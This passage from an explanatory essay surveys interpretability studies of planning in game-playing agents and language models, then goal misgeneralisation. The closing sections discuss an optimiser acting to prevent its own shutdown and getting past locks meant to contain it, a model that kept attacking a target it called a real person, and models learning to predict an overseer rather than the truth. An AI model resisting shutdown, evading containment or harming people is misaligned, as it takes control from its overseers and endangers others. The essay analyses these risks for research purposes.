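Taufeeque and colleagues tested each part of this account. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference. When they removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two equally good routes both stayed active.

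The researchers tested the pruning step by changing the negative values at walls to positive ones. In one level, the plan then ran through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change kept neighbouring parts of a plan from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions. Four more networks, trained from different starting weights, had the same kinds of channels and kernels.

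This work also showed that the earlier probes had given some weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Changing the activations along a probe's weights for the agent's movement altered the agent's next move in 20.7% of attempts, while changing the path channels for that movement did so in 53.2%.

### Where the Sokoban planner fails

The network trained only on 10-by-10 grids. To test it on larger ones, the researchers replaced its final layers, which accept only that size, with a small probe that reads out the next move. In a level where the route zigzags through alleys, the network succeeded on grids up to 15 by 15 and failed on all larger ones. The values in the path channels faded as the plan grew longer, so the two ends of the plan never met.

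Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let the network solve the zigzag level on grids up to 25 by 25. Larger multipliers could make the activations chaotic and leave the plan stuck in a loop. Tests within the familiar range would not have revealed the network's limit. Knowing the mechanism suggested this partial repair.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess program that combines a network with a search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone, which takes a position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. The earlier tests on altered chess games used a different network, and its moves alone could not show whether it looked ahead.

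Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 chess puzzles with a single winning move that Leela found and a weaker network missed. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook moves to h4 with checkmate on the third move, counting both players' turns. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

They tested this by activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a second position that differed in one small detail, chosen because it changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, but replaced its activations for one square with those from the altered position. In the middle layers, replacing the third move's destination reduced the log-odds of the winning move by an average of up to 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first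 move's destination and the altered square, the most influential other square reduced them by only 0.55.

The researchers also found an attention head (a component that passes information between squares) that often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. The head has 4,096 connections between squares, and setting only the one between these two destinations to zero reduced the log-odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

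These results show that Leela uses information about a later move in some difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play, which they would call search. They also selected puzzles that call for look-ahead and that Leela solves, so the results do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary games.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined whether Leela considers alternative lines of play. He collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if the network compares where the two lines lead.

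Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though a probe decoded the seventh poorly. The effects varied greatly with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved. It also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. A general search procedure should depend less on such details. Cruz concludes that his evidence cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

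A newer Leela network seems to process candidate moves mostly in parallel. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into many small features and, for each of the network's top two moves, listed the 100 features that affected it most. The average overlap implies that the two lists shared roughly 13 features.

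Lin and colleagues also examined a position in which the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a quieter pawn move. Removing one of the player's pawns, which had no part in the checkmate, raised the checkmate's probability to 91.7%. They traced the error to features that gave too much weight to defence.

### Winning moves that the network drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, showed that errors of this kind are common in difficult puzzles. They used the same network as Jenner and colleagues and read out a move at each of its 15 layers by switching off the later layers' contributions. Often the move at a middle layer was the winning one, but the network's final output was a different move. They call puzzles where this happens forgotten puzzles.

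The 8,648 forgotten puzzles came from a large public collection and were hard enough for a weaker network to miss. The set includes only puzzles where Leela gave each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50% once the earlier ones had been played, so Leela could finish the winning line even though it did not play the first move. The same difficulty filters gave 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved.

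In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, meaning the player fell behind in material along the way. The winning first move was usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of cases Leela chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the puzzles ended in checkmate.

One explanation would be that look-ahead had failed in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the 2024 tests and found that it was still working:

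- The destination of the third move still had an unusually large effect on the probability of the winning move.
- Cutting the single connection from the third move's destination to the first still reduced the log-odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.
- Probes could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles.

The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than in solved puzzles, partly because Leela gave the winning move a lower probability to begin with.

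The researchers then looked for what had overruled the winning move. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change some feature of the position, such as the safety of the player's king:

Δc = Σₘ π(m) Δcₘ.

Here π(m) is the probability that the layer gives move m, and Δcₘ is how much the move changes the feature, in hundredths of a pawn. Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 40 and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives them probabilities of 70% and 30% scores 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × 10 = −25. A later layer that gives them 20% and 80% scores 0. In Leela, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and the late layers shifted towards safer ones.

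To test whether this shift caused the errors, Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's activations in the direction that most reduced its preference for safety. The change worked best at the second-to-last layer, where it made Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved, raising its solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Changes in random directions helped much less.

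This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors, but the change may do more than stop one process from overriding another. With the change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Because many of the solutions are sacrifices and checks, a general bias towards aggressive moves would help even where look-ahead had found nothing.

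For the same reason, some middle layers may have ranked the winning move first simply because of a bias towards attacking moves. The researchers looked at puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the winning move first. When they cut the main look-ahead connection, the move lost its top rank in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, something else kept it there, which could be other look-ahead connections or a bias towards checks.

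### Which process decides the move

The preference for safety is usually an advantage. In a tournament between the layers, the second-to-last layer reached a rating of 1,670 and the full network reached 2,268. That gap corresponds to an expected score of about 97% for the stronger player. The final layer makes Leela much stronger overall, although it causes many of the errors in the forgotten puzzles.

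Training did not directly reward those errors. Leela's network is trained to match the results of its own search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles to find what the training target would have been. On average, the target gave the winning move 93.1% of the weight, and in 77.5% of puzzles the second-to-last layer matched the target better than the final output did. The researchers think these positions most likely never occurred in training. The network seems to have learned a preference that was right in most training positions and applied it to positions where it was wrong.

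One network can therefore contain both a planner and heuristics that override it. A researcher who found Leela's look-ahead and predicted that it would play the winning move would have been wrong in all 8,648 positions. Someone who saw only the wrong moves might mistakenly conclude that Leela could not find the solutions. To predict its behaviour in rare positions, we would need examples where look-ahead and the preference for safety favour different moves, just as we needed blue doors to tell the two maze agents apart. Ordinary games may contain too few such examples.

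The full chess program has search as a safeguard, which the network alone lacks. Given enough time, search finds the winning move in forgotten puzzles, although the final layer's preference for safety delays this. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but tested the cause in only one, and they do not know exactly how the network implements this preference.

The location of a mechanism within a network may also change with the input. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studies Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players at a rating the user chooses. Litman removed each attention head in turn and calculated the average layer of the heads, weighted by how much each one affected a move. As the rating rose from 700 to 2,500, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks,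 in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, even though the network's weights stayed the same. A researcher who located the important heads at one rating could therefore look in the wrong place at another.

### Whether these planners are optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the Sokoban agent meets this definition. It represents several possible routes at once, its kernels encode where each push leads, and the values used to choose between routes are lowered by walls and raised by targets. They conclude that learned optimisers which act in an environment do exist.

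The weakest part of this case is the objective. Training deducted 0.1 points of reward per step, so an agent that had learned this objective would score long routes lower. The path channels do not record route length. The agent usually picks the shortest route only because chains grow at a fixed speed and the shortest connects first.

Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two partly finished routes, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When both routes had two squares left, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. In ordinary levels no route is partly finished at the start, so this rule and a true preference for short routes would usually give the same result.

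Whether the agent counts as an optimiser depends on how strictly we read "represented". It has channels that mark the targets, and the positive values that spread from them determine which routes survive. That seems enough to say that it searches for a way to get boxes onto targets, but not that it searches for the highest reward. The researchers also cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving it by a single square sometimes changes its plan for no good reason.

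The case for Leela's network is weaker. It learned to match the results of a search, which it might do by recognising patterns, and nobody has found an objective inside it that it uses to compare lines of play. A separate output estimates who will win from a given position. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move above the one after the move Leela chose. A planner that tried both moves and compared the results by this estimate would nearly always have preferred the winning one. Leela's network contains a usable measure of success and some look-ahead, but in these positions it does not choose its move by combining them.

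## Rules of thumb and planning inside language and sequence models

In chess and Sokoban, researchers can check a network's plan against the rules of the game. Ordinary text rarely has one best next word, so much of the work on language models uses narrow tasks with known answers, such as sums and rhymes. Researchers have also trained similar networks on planetary orbits, where they know which physical laws a good predictor could use.

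### Arithmetic from many weak rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, investigated how language models of the time solved arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68 without writing out steps. They concluded that the models combined many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than recalling memorised answers or following a general procedure like the column subtraction that children learn at school. Neither the heuristics nor column subtraction compares outcomes, so the study did not test for an optimiser, but it shows how closely a collection of heuristics can imitate a general method.

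They worked mainly with Llama3-8B, a Meta model whose tokenizer represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. They used activation patching, replacing the model's activations on one sum with those from another, such as 21 + 17. They found that a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where the middle and late layers produced the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to get the sums right.

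The researchers then recorded how strongly each important neuron responded to different pairs of numbers. One neuron responded to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded when a number or the answer left a certain remainder when divided by a particular number or matched a digit pattern (such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place), or when the two numbers were identical. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule.

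The table below shows how such rules could single out the answer to 226 − 68. The first rule is the one just described, and the other two are invented examples of kinds of rules that Nikankin and colleagues found.

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 168 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| 155 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
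| 188 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |

If each rule adds 3 to an answer's score, 158 is about 20 times (e³) as probable as any of the others. But if the first neuron fails to respond to this pair of numbers, 158 ties with 128 and 188, because the other two rules cannot distinguish between numbers that are 30 apart. Column subtraction, by contrast, works for every pair of numbers, whatever their length.

Neurons that respond too weakly seem to explain many of the model's errors. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the sums it got wrong, but the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on those sums. When the researchers silenced all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. We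 would expect a partial drop if several rules contribute to each answer.

The researchers chose the categories by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this may have imposed human ideas on the network. The line between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm is also blurred, because the three kinds of rule in the table would always give the right answer if they covered every range and remainder and never misfired. All four models are old, so the finding does not show how current models do arithmetic.

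### An orbit model adapted to new tasks

Neurons show how parts of a network behave, but the whole network can also be tested by training it on something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with a Transformer that predicted the orbits of planets. Johannes Kepler had described orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law that also applies to much else:

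F = Gm₁m₂/r².

Here F is the gravitational force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model could predict orbits well using either man's account.

The Transformer had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe to test whether the model relied on Newton's laws. The probe is based on the idea that how a model generalises from a few examples shows which situations it treats as alike.

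The method is easiest to follow in another of their experiments, in which a network reads a list of moves along a row of five squares. Starting from square 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on square 2. The probe works as follows:

1. Assign each square a 0 or a 1 at random.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 lists of moves, each labelled with the digit of the square where it ends.
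3. Record the copy's answers for new lists.
4. Repeat with new random digits, for 100 copies in all.

A network that keeps track of the squares should give the same answer to any two lists that end on the same square, and often different answers to lists that end on different squares. The two scores are

R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states),

rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary, because a network that answered 0 every time would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0.

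Vafa and colleagues also used the probe on the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces after a list of moves. They compared Transformers that had first learned to predict moves with ones that had not.

| | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Five squares, no earlier training | 0.268 | 0.742 |
| Five squares, after learning to predict moves | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| Othello, no earlier training | 0.708 | 0.843 |
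| Othello, after learning to predict moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

After training on Othello games, the network's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time. Yet it was no better than an untrained network at treating two move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and it was worse at telling different boards apart. It had particular difficulty with boards that allow the same next moves, scoring 0.458 on D-IB, a measure of how well it tells boards apart, compared with 0.625 for other pairs. Predicting legal moves never requires distinguishing such boards, just as mazes with only red doors never require an agent to distinguish doors from red things.

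For the orbits, the researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the model on quantities that depended only on the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits that differed greatly in these respects, and different predictions for orbits that were nearly the same.

They then fine-tuned the Transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force. A program searched for the formula that best fitted the Transformer's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When a simple comparison method received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the Transformer behaves as if it had pieced together separate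 heuristics.

### Objections to the probe

The five formulas do not necessarily mean that the network had five laws. One fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and if they were inaccurate, the search could have fitted a different formula to the errors in each sample. The comparison method also had an easier task than the Transformer, which could not work out a planet's mass from the positions because that mass hardly affects the planet's own orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data, but the network then had to memorise something about each system. With two bodies of similar mass, the Transformer still failed to produce Newton's law.

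A more general objection is that fine-tuning a model on a little new data may not reveal what the model used before. Fine-tuning changes the weights and may connect the new output to whichever internal signal is easiest to use. The scores do depend on the amount of new data, so they describe the model and the fine-tuning procedure together. For the Othello Transformer, D-IB rose from 0.363 with ten examples to 0.853 with 500, while R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578.

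The scores may not predict success on new tasks either. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello networks to judge which player had more pieces, which depends on the whole board. The pretrained Transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%, although the untrained one scored better on the probe. The paper reports correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between performance on three such tasks and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and concludes that networks with better scores transfer better. But it gives these correlations without a sign. Recalculating the ones for accuracy from the published scores gives negative correlations of nearly the same size, so networks with a higher ratio did worse. Much of this correlation comes from one untrained network with an extreme ratio, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

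*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the orbit model's coordinates were tokenised. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. A linear probe recovered positions from the tokens' internal representations with an R² of only about 0.86. Such imprecise positions make it hard for a network to calculate a force that depends on distance.

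They trained new networks on plain numerical coordinates and added some noise to make long predictions more stable. What these networks represented depended on how many past positions they could see.

| Positions visible | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

A network that sees only two positions has little choice but to use something like the force. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

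rₜ₊₁ = 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aΔt²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a planet circles at a distance of 1, in units that make its acceleration 1 towards the sun. With a time step of 0.2, it moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). The formula gives 2 − 0.980 − 0.04 = 0.980 for the next horizontal coordinate and 0.199 for the vertical one, which is correct to three decimal places.

The network with the longer history seems to have learned Kepler's account, and it predicted orbits more accurately. So a model that fails a test for Newton's law may still have a coherent world model of another kind. But Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they did not show that either network relied on the quantities they probed for. They suggest that only a Newtonian model would cope with situations radically unlike its training. One could test this by giving a planet a sudden push. A network that fits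 one ellipse to 100 positions should mispredict the orbit for many steps, while one that uses the last two positions should recover almost at once.

### Planning for a coming word

The choice between "a" and "an" in English is a simple test of whether a language model looks ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model must first produce "an". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used this test on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

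Under one definition, a model is planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). Evidence that the later word can be read from the activations is not enough. If a model is printing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of the numbers to come, but printing them requires no plan.

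All the models usually chose "a" when it was correct. The smallest two never chose "an", the middle sizes sometimes did, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose it in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Hanna and Ameisen broke the models' activations into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept, and found features for words such as "accountant" that were active before the article. Switching these features off made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying their activity by five greatly improved performance in cases where models had wrongly chosen "a".

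A model that had stored "an accountant" as a single phrase could produce the same result without planning. But the models also had planning features in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the verb depends on the answer to a subtraction and "is 1" is less likely to be a stored phrase. Smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog". These results are good evidence that an upcoming word can influence an earlier one, but they don't show that the model compares several possible endings, as a learned optimiser would.

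Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different rhyme. The largest model then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for the original rhyme without the intervention. But the words earlier in the second line did not suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did. The models planned forward but showed little sign of planning backward, although larger models sometimes prepared for short phrases such as "in the night".

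In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where models store the rhyme. They tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, before the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. For example, if the first line ended in "fright", they used activations from a couplet whose first line ended in "fear".

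| | Highest rate of the new rhyme after replacing the last word's activations | After replacing the line break's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | High in early layers, then falls sharply | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | Near zero |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% | Near zero |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the line break. The others continued to draw on the last word of the first line, so they may not have computed the rhyme until they had to produce it. In Gemma, five attention heads carried most of the information to the line break, and replacing their contributions alone produced the new rhyme 57% of the time. The study used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% figure has a range of 48% to 78%, but the difference between the models is far larger than this uncertainty. The difference also means that size alone does not determine whether a model stores a rhyme in advance.

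### Larger models and models trained to reason

These open models are smaller than the leading ones, and larger models show evidence of longer-range planning. Hanna and Ameisen describe earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Changing its internal representation of "rabbit" changed the rhyme and the words leading up to it, which meets both conditions for planning.

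*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that converts activations into sentences. Anthropic reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet, the tool's output described a plan to end on "rabbit" before the model reached that word. As with the line breaks in Qwen and Llama, this output alone does not prove that the model used the plan.

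To count as an optimiser, a model would also have to consider alternatives. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models kept information about correct continuations they did not choose. On the short version of one task, the measure of this information was 7.6 times as high as for unrelated decoys, but only 1.45 times as high on a longer version. *Before the Choice* (2026) cautions that such a signal could come from the model working out where each option leads, from the model simply storing how the options are related, or from the decoder itself learning to reconstruct the answer.

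Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an" before "accountant", so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. But when a model trains on its own output, as it does in many kinds of reinforcement learning, an early mistake stays in the text. Models trained to reason in writing might therefore plan further ahead.

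In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained by reinforcement learning. They used a probe to try to predict the final answer from the activations at each point in the models' written reasoning. In one task, the models had to say whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times in a list. For the smaller model, the probe did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, after which the probe was more than 90% accurate. On easier tasks, the activations sometimes contained a rough guess at the answer from the start.

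Xu and colleagues describe this as a "myopic" planning horizon. But someone who plans to count digits one by one also doesn't know the total until the end. The result shows that the models had not computed the answer early, but a separate test would be needed to show whether they had planned the steps. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) found that reasoning models represent their own future behaviours separately from other information, and that changing these representations steers the models effectively.

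How much a model appears to plan may also depend on how much it has already written. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, had two small models write lists of 60 random human heights. As the lists grew, the models' activations predicted later numbers increasingly well, with R² for a number eight tokens ahead approaching 0.8 in one model and 1 in the other. They argue that a model plans more steadily once its context consists mostly of its own text. But a list that settles into a repeating pattern, like the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, would also become more predictable without any planning.

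In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published broader evidence in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later, on average over 1,000 texts. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, only a few of these patterns were strongly active at any moment, and they often stood for concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences but struggled with more complex reasoning.

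The same researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the corresponding patterns largely reversed the improvement. What the model might say later therefore affected what it did beforehand. This is stronger evidence than a readable plan, although a principle can guide an action without the model comparing where different actions lead.

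## How flexible and fixed responses lead to goal misgeneralisation

A model can pursue the wrong goal whether or not it plans. In a new situation, its abilities and its goal can fail independently. An agent that loses its abilities usually achieves nothing, but one that keeps them while pursuing the wrong goal can use them all to do damage.

### Failures of capability and failures of goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both failures in a single agent, which other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world. The correct order changed between episodes. The agent received a reward for visiting the right sphere and a penalty for visiting the wrong one. During training, a partner bot often walked the correct route, and the agent learned to follow it and to remember the route if the bot disappeared.

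When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a failure of capability. In another test, they kept the view normal but replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and incurred repeated penalties. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually end with a reward of 0 or 1.

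The agent's input included its past reward, so it could in principle have detected that the partner was wrong. But it responded to a cue, the partner's path, rather than to the consequences of following it. The cue had been perfectly reliable in training, so training had never required the agent to check it.

Shah and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralisation only if the model could do the intended task in the new setting, at least after a little tuning, and its behaviour fits some other goal. The model does not have to represent that goal internally. The upside-down agent does not count because its behaviour did not fit any goal.

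### The CoinRun and maze experiments

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations. In one game, CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The agents trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The experimenters then moved the coin to random places, and made similar changes in three other tasks.

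| Task | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Generally ignored the coin and went to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a yellow line | Yellow line in a random place | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time (102 cases) |
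| Keys and chests, with a reward for each chest opened | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The failure in CoinRun is easy to underestimate because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Even that small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava better, so collecting the coin in most levels is little evidence that an agent is pursuing it.

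Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training reduced the error. Agents were much more likely to pursue the coin when just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) had a randomly placed coin, and higher proportions helped further. The maze agents changed less readily. When the experimenters placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged that region, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

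The researchers also examined the agent's critic, a part of the network that predicts future reward and guides training. Across 950 images from CoinRun, the critic gave much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. But when they made the end wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot the critic rated highest. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the part of the network that chose actions had learned to go right. As in Leela's chess network, an internal measure of success did not determine behaviour.

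These agents are tiny by current standards, and the experimenters designed most of the tests to produce the failure. The results show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how often it happens in today's models.

### A formal definition

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the failure mathematically. They treat an agent as a function that gives a policy for each distribution of situations, which resembles a reaction norm with whole policies in place of traits. Let U be the training objective and S the set of training distributions. The agent goal misgeneralises on a new set of distributions, S̃, if

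1. its policies are optimal for U in every distribution in S; and
2. its policies in S̃ are optimal for some other objective, Ũ, but earn far less than the best possible score on U.

This can happen when training is ambiguous, meaning that U and Ũ have the same optimal policies in every training distribution. In the cheese maze, U gives 1 point for reaching the cheese and Ũ gives 1 point for reaching the upper right corner. While the cheese is in the corner, U and Ũ have the same best routes. Once the cheese moves, an agent that takes the shortest route to the corner may score 1 on Ũ and 0 on U.

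Friedl and colleagues prove that if training is ambiguous in this way and could produce any agent that is optimal in training, it may produce one that goal misgeneralises. This is because an agent that pursues Ũ makes no mistakes in training, so training does not rule it out.

The proof shows only what is possible. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, as the preference for yellow gems over red lines shows, and that bias could favour the intended goal. The definition is also idealised, since real agents are rarely optimal. A CoinRun agent that gets the coin by accident in 59% of levels is arguably not doing "far" worse than the best possible agent.

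The same problem affects honesty. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and every label in the training data is right. A model could learn to predict whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only when a fault is too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is when people would most want the model's help. Friedl and colleagues prove that training cannot guarantee an honest agent if it depends only on behaviour and does not favour some equally capable agents over others.

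### Flexible means and a fixed end

The CoinRun agent jumps, waits and dodges differently in every level, but always ends up on the right. Its route is plastic and its destination is canalised, although Langosco and colleagues do not use these terms. Like the thermostat, the agent varies its actions but reaches the same outcome. This makes it good at the game during training.

The combination comes from what varied in training. Obstacles differed between levels, so the agent had to learn to respond to them. The coin was always in the same place, so the agent would have gained nothing by responding to its position, just as organisms gain nothing from plasticity in a stable environment. The agent therefore has a steep reaction norm for obstacles and a nearly flat one for the coin.

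According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation requires a training environment varied enough to teach robust skills and a substitute goal that matches the real one in training but not in the test. Together, these conditions mean that training varied how the agent had to reach the goal much more than it varied the goal itself. If it had varied neither, the agent would probably have memorised a few sequences of moves that failed in new levels.

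The harm a wrong target does depends on how flexible the rest of the agent is. Suppose three agents all go to the right-hand end of a level, where they now lose 10 points.

- The **heuristic** agent has a stored response to each familiar pattern of obstacles.
- The **hybrid** can get past familiar obstacles in any arrangement, but always heads right.
- The **optimiser** has an accurate world model and searches for a plan that will take it to the right-hand end.

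The table gives invented chances of reaching the end, with the average loss in brackets.

| Level | Heuristic | Hybrid | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar obstacles, familiar patterns | 95% (9.5 points) | 95% (9.5 points) | 95% (9.5 points) |
| Familiar obstacles, new patterns | 5% (0.5 points) | 95% (9.5 points) | 95% (9.5 points) |
| A locked gate, with a lever far to the left | 0% (0 points) | 0% (0 points) | 95% (9.5 points) |

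In familiar surroundings, the three agents do equal harm. As the surroundings change, the heuristic agent fails first, which limits the damage it does. The hybrid keeps going as long as it meets the kinds of obstacle that varied in training, but the gate stops it. The optimiser predicts what the lever will do and goes left to pull it.

If people had locked the gate to keep agents out, the lock would guard against the hybrid but not the optimiser. The same applies to shutdown. An optimiser whose world model includes its operators might predict that they will switch it off and act to prevent this, even if it never met this situation in training. A hybrid would resist only if its training had taught it a suitable response. This limits an agent trained on one video game much more than it limits a language model, whose training text describes almost every kind of obstacle and ways round it.

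Better information might not correct any of these agents. The optimiser might represent the coin's new position accurately and still ignore it, because its objective does not include the coin. This is one possible explanation for why Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking a target that it said was a real person.

A wrong target is also harder to notice in a flexible agent. The heuristic agent gets stuck in the first unfamiliar level, which alerts its developers to a problem. The hybrid and the optimiser finish every level they can, so a developer who measures only how far they get will see steady success.

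### Whether "goal" adds anything to "heuristic for going right"

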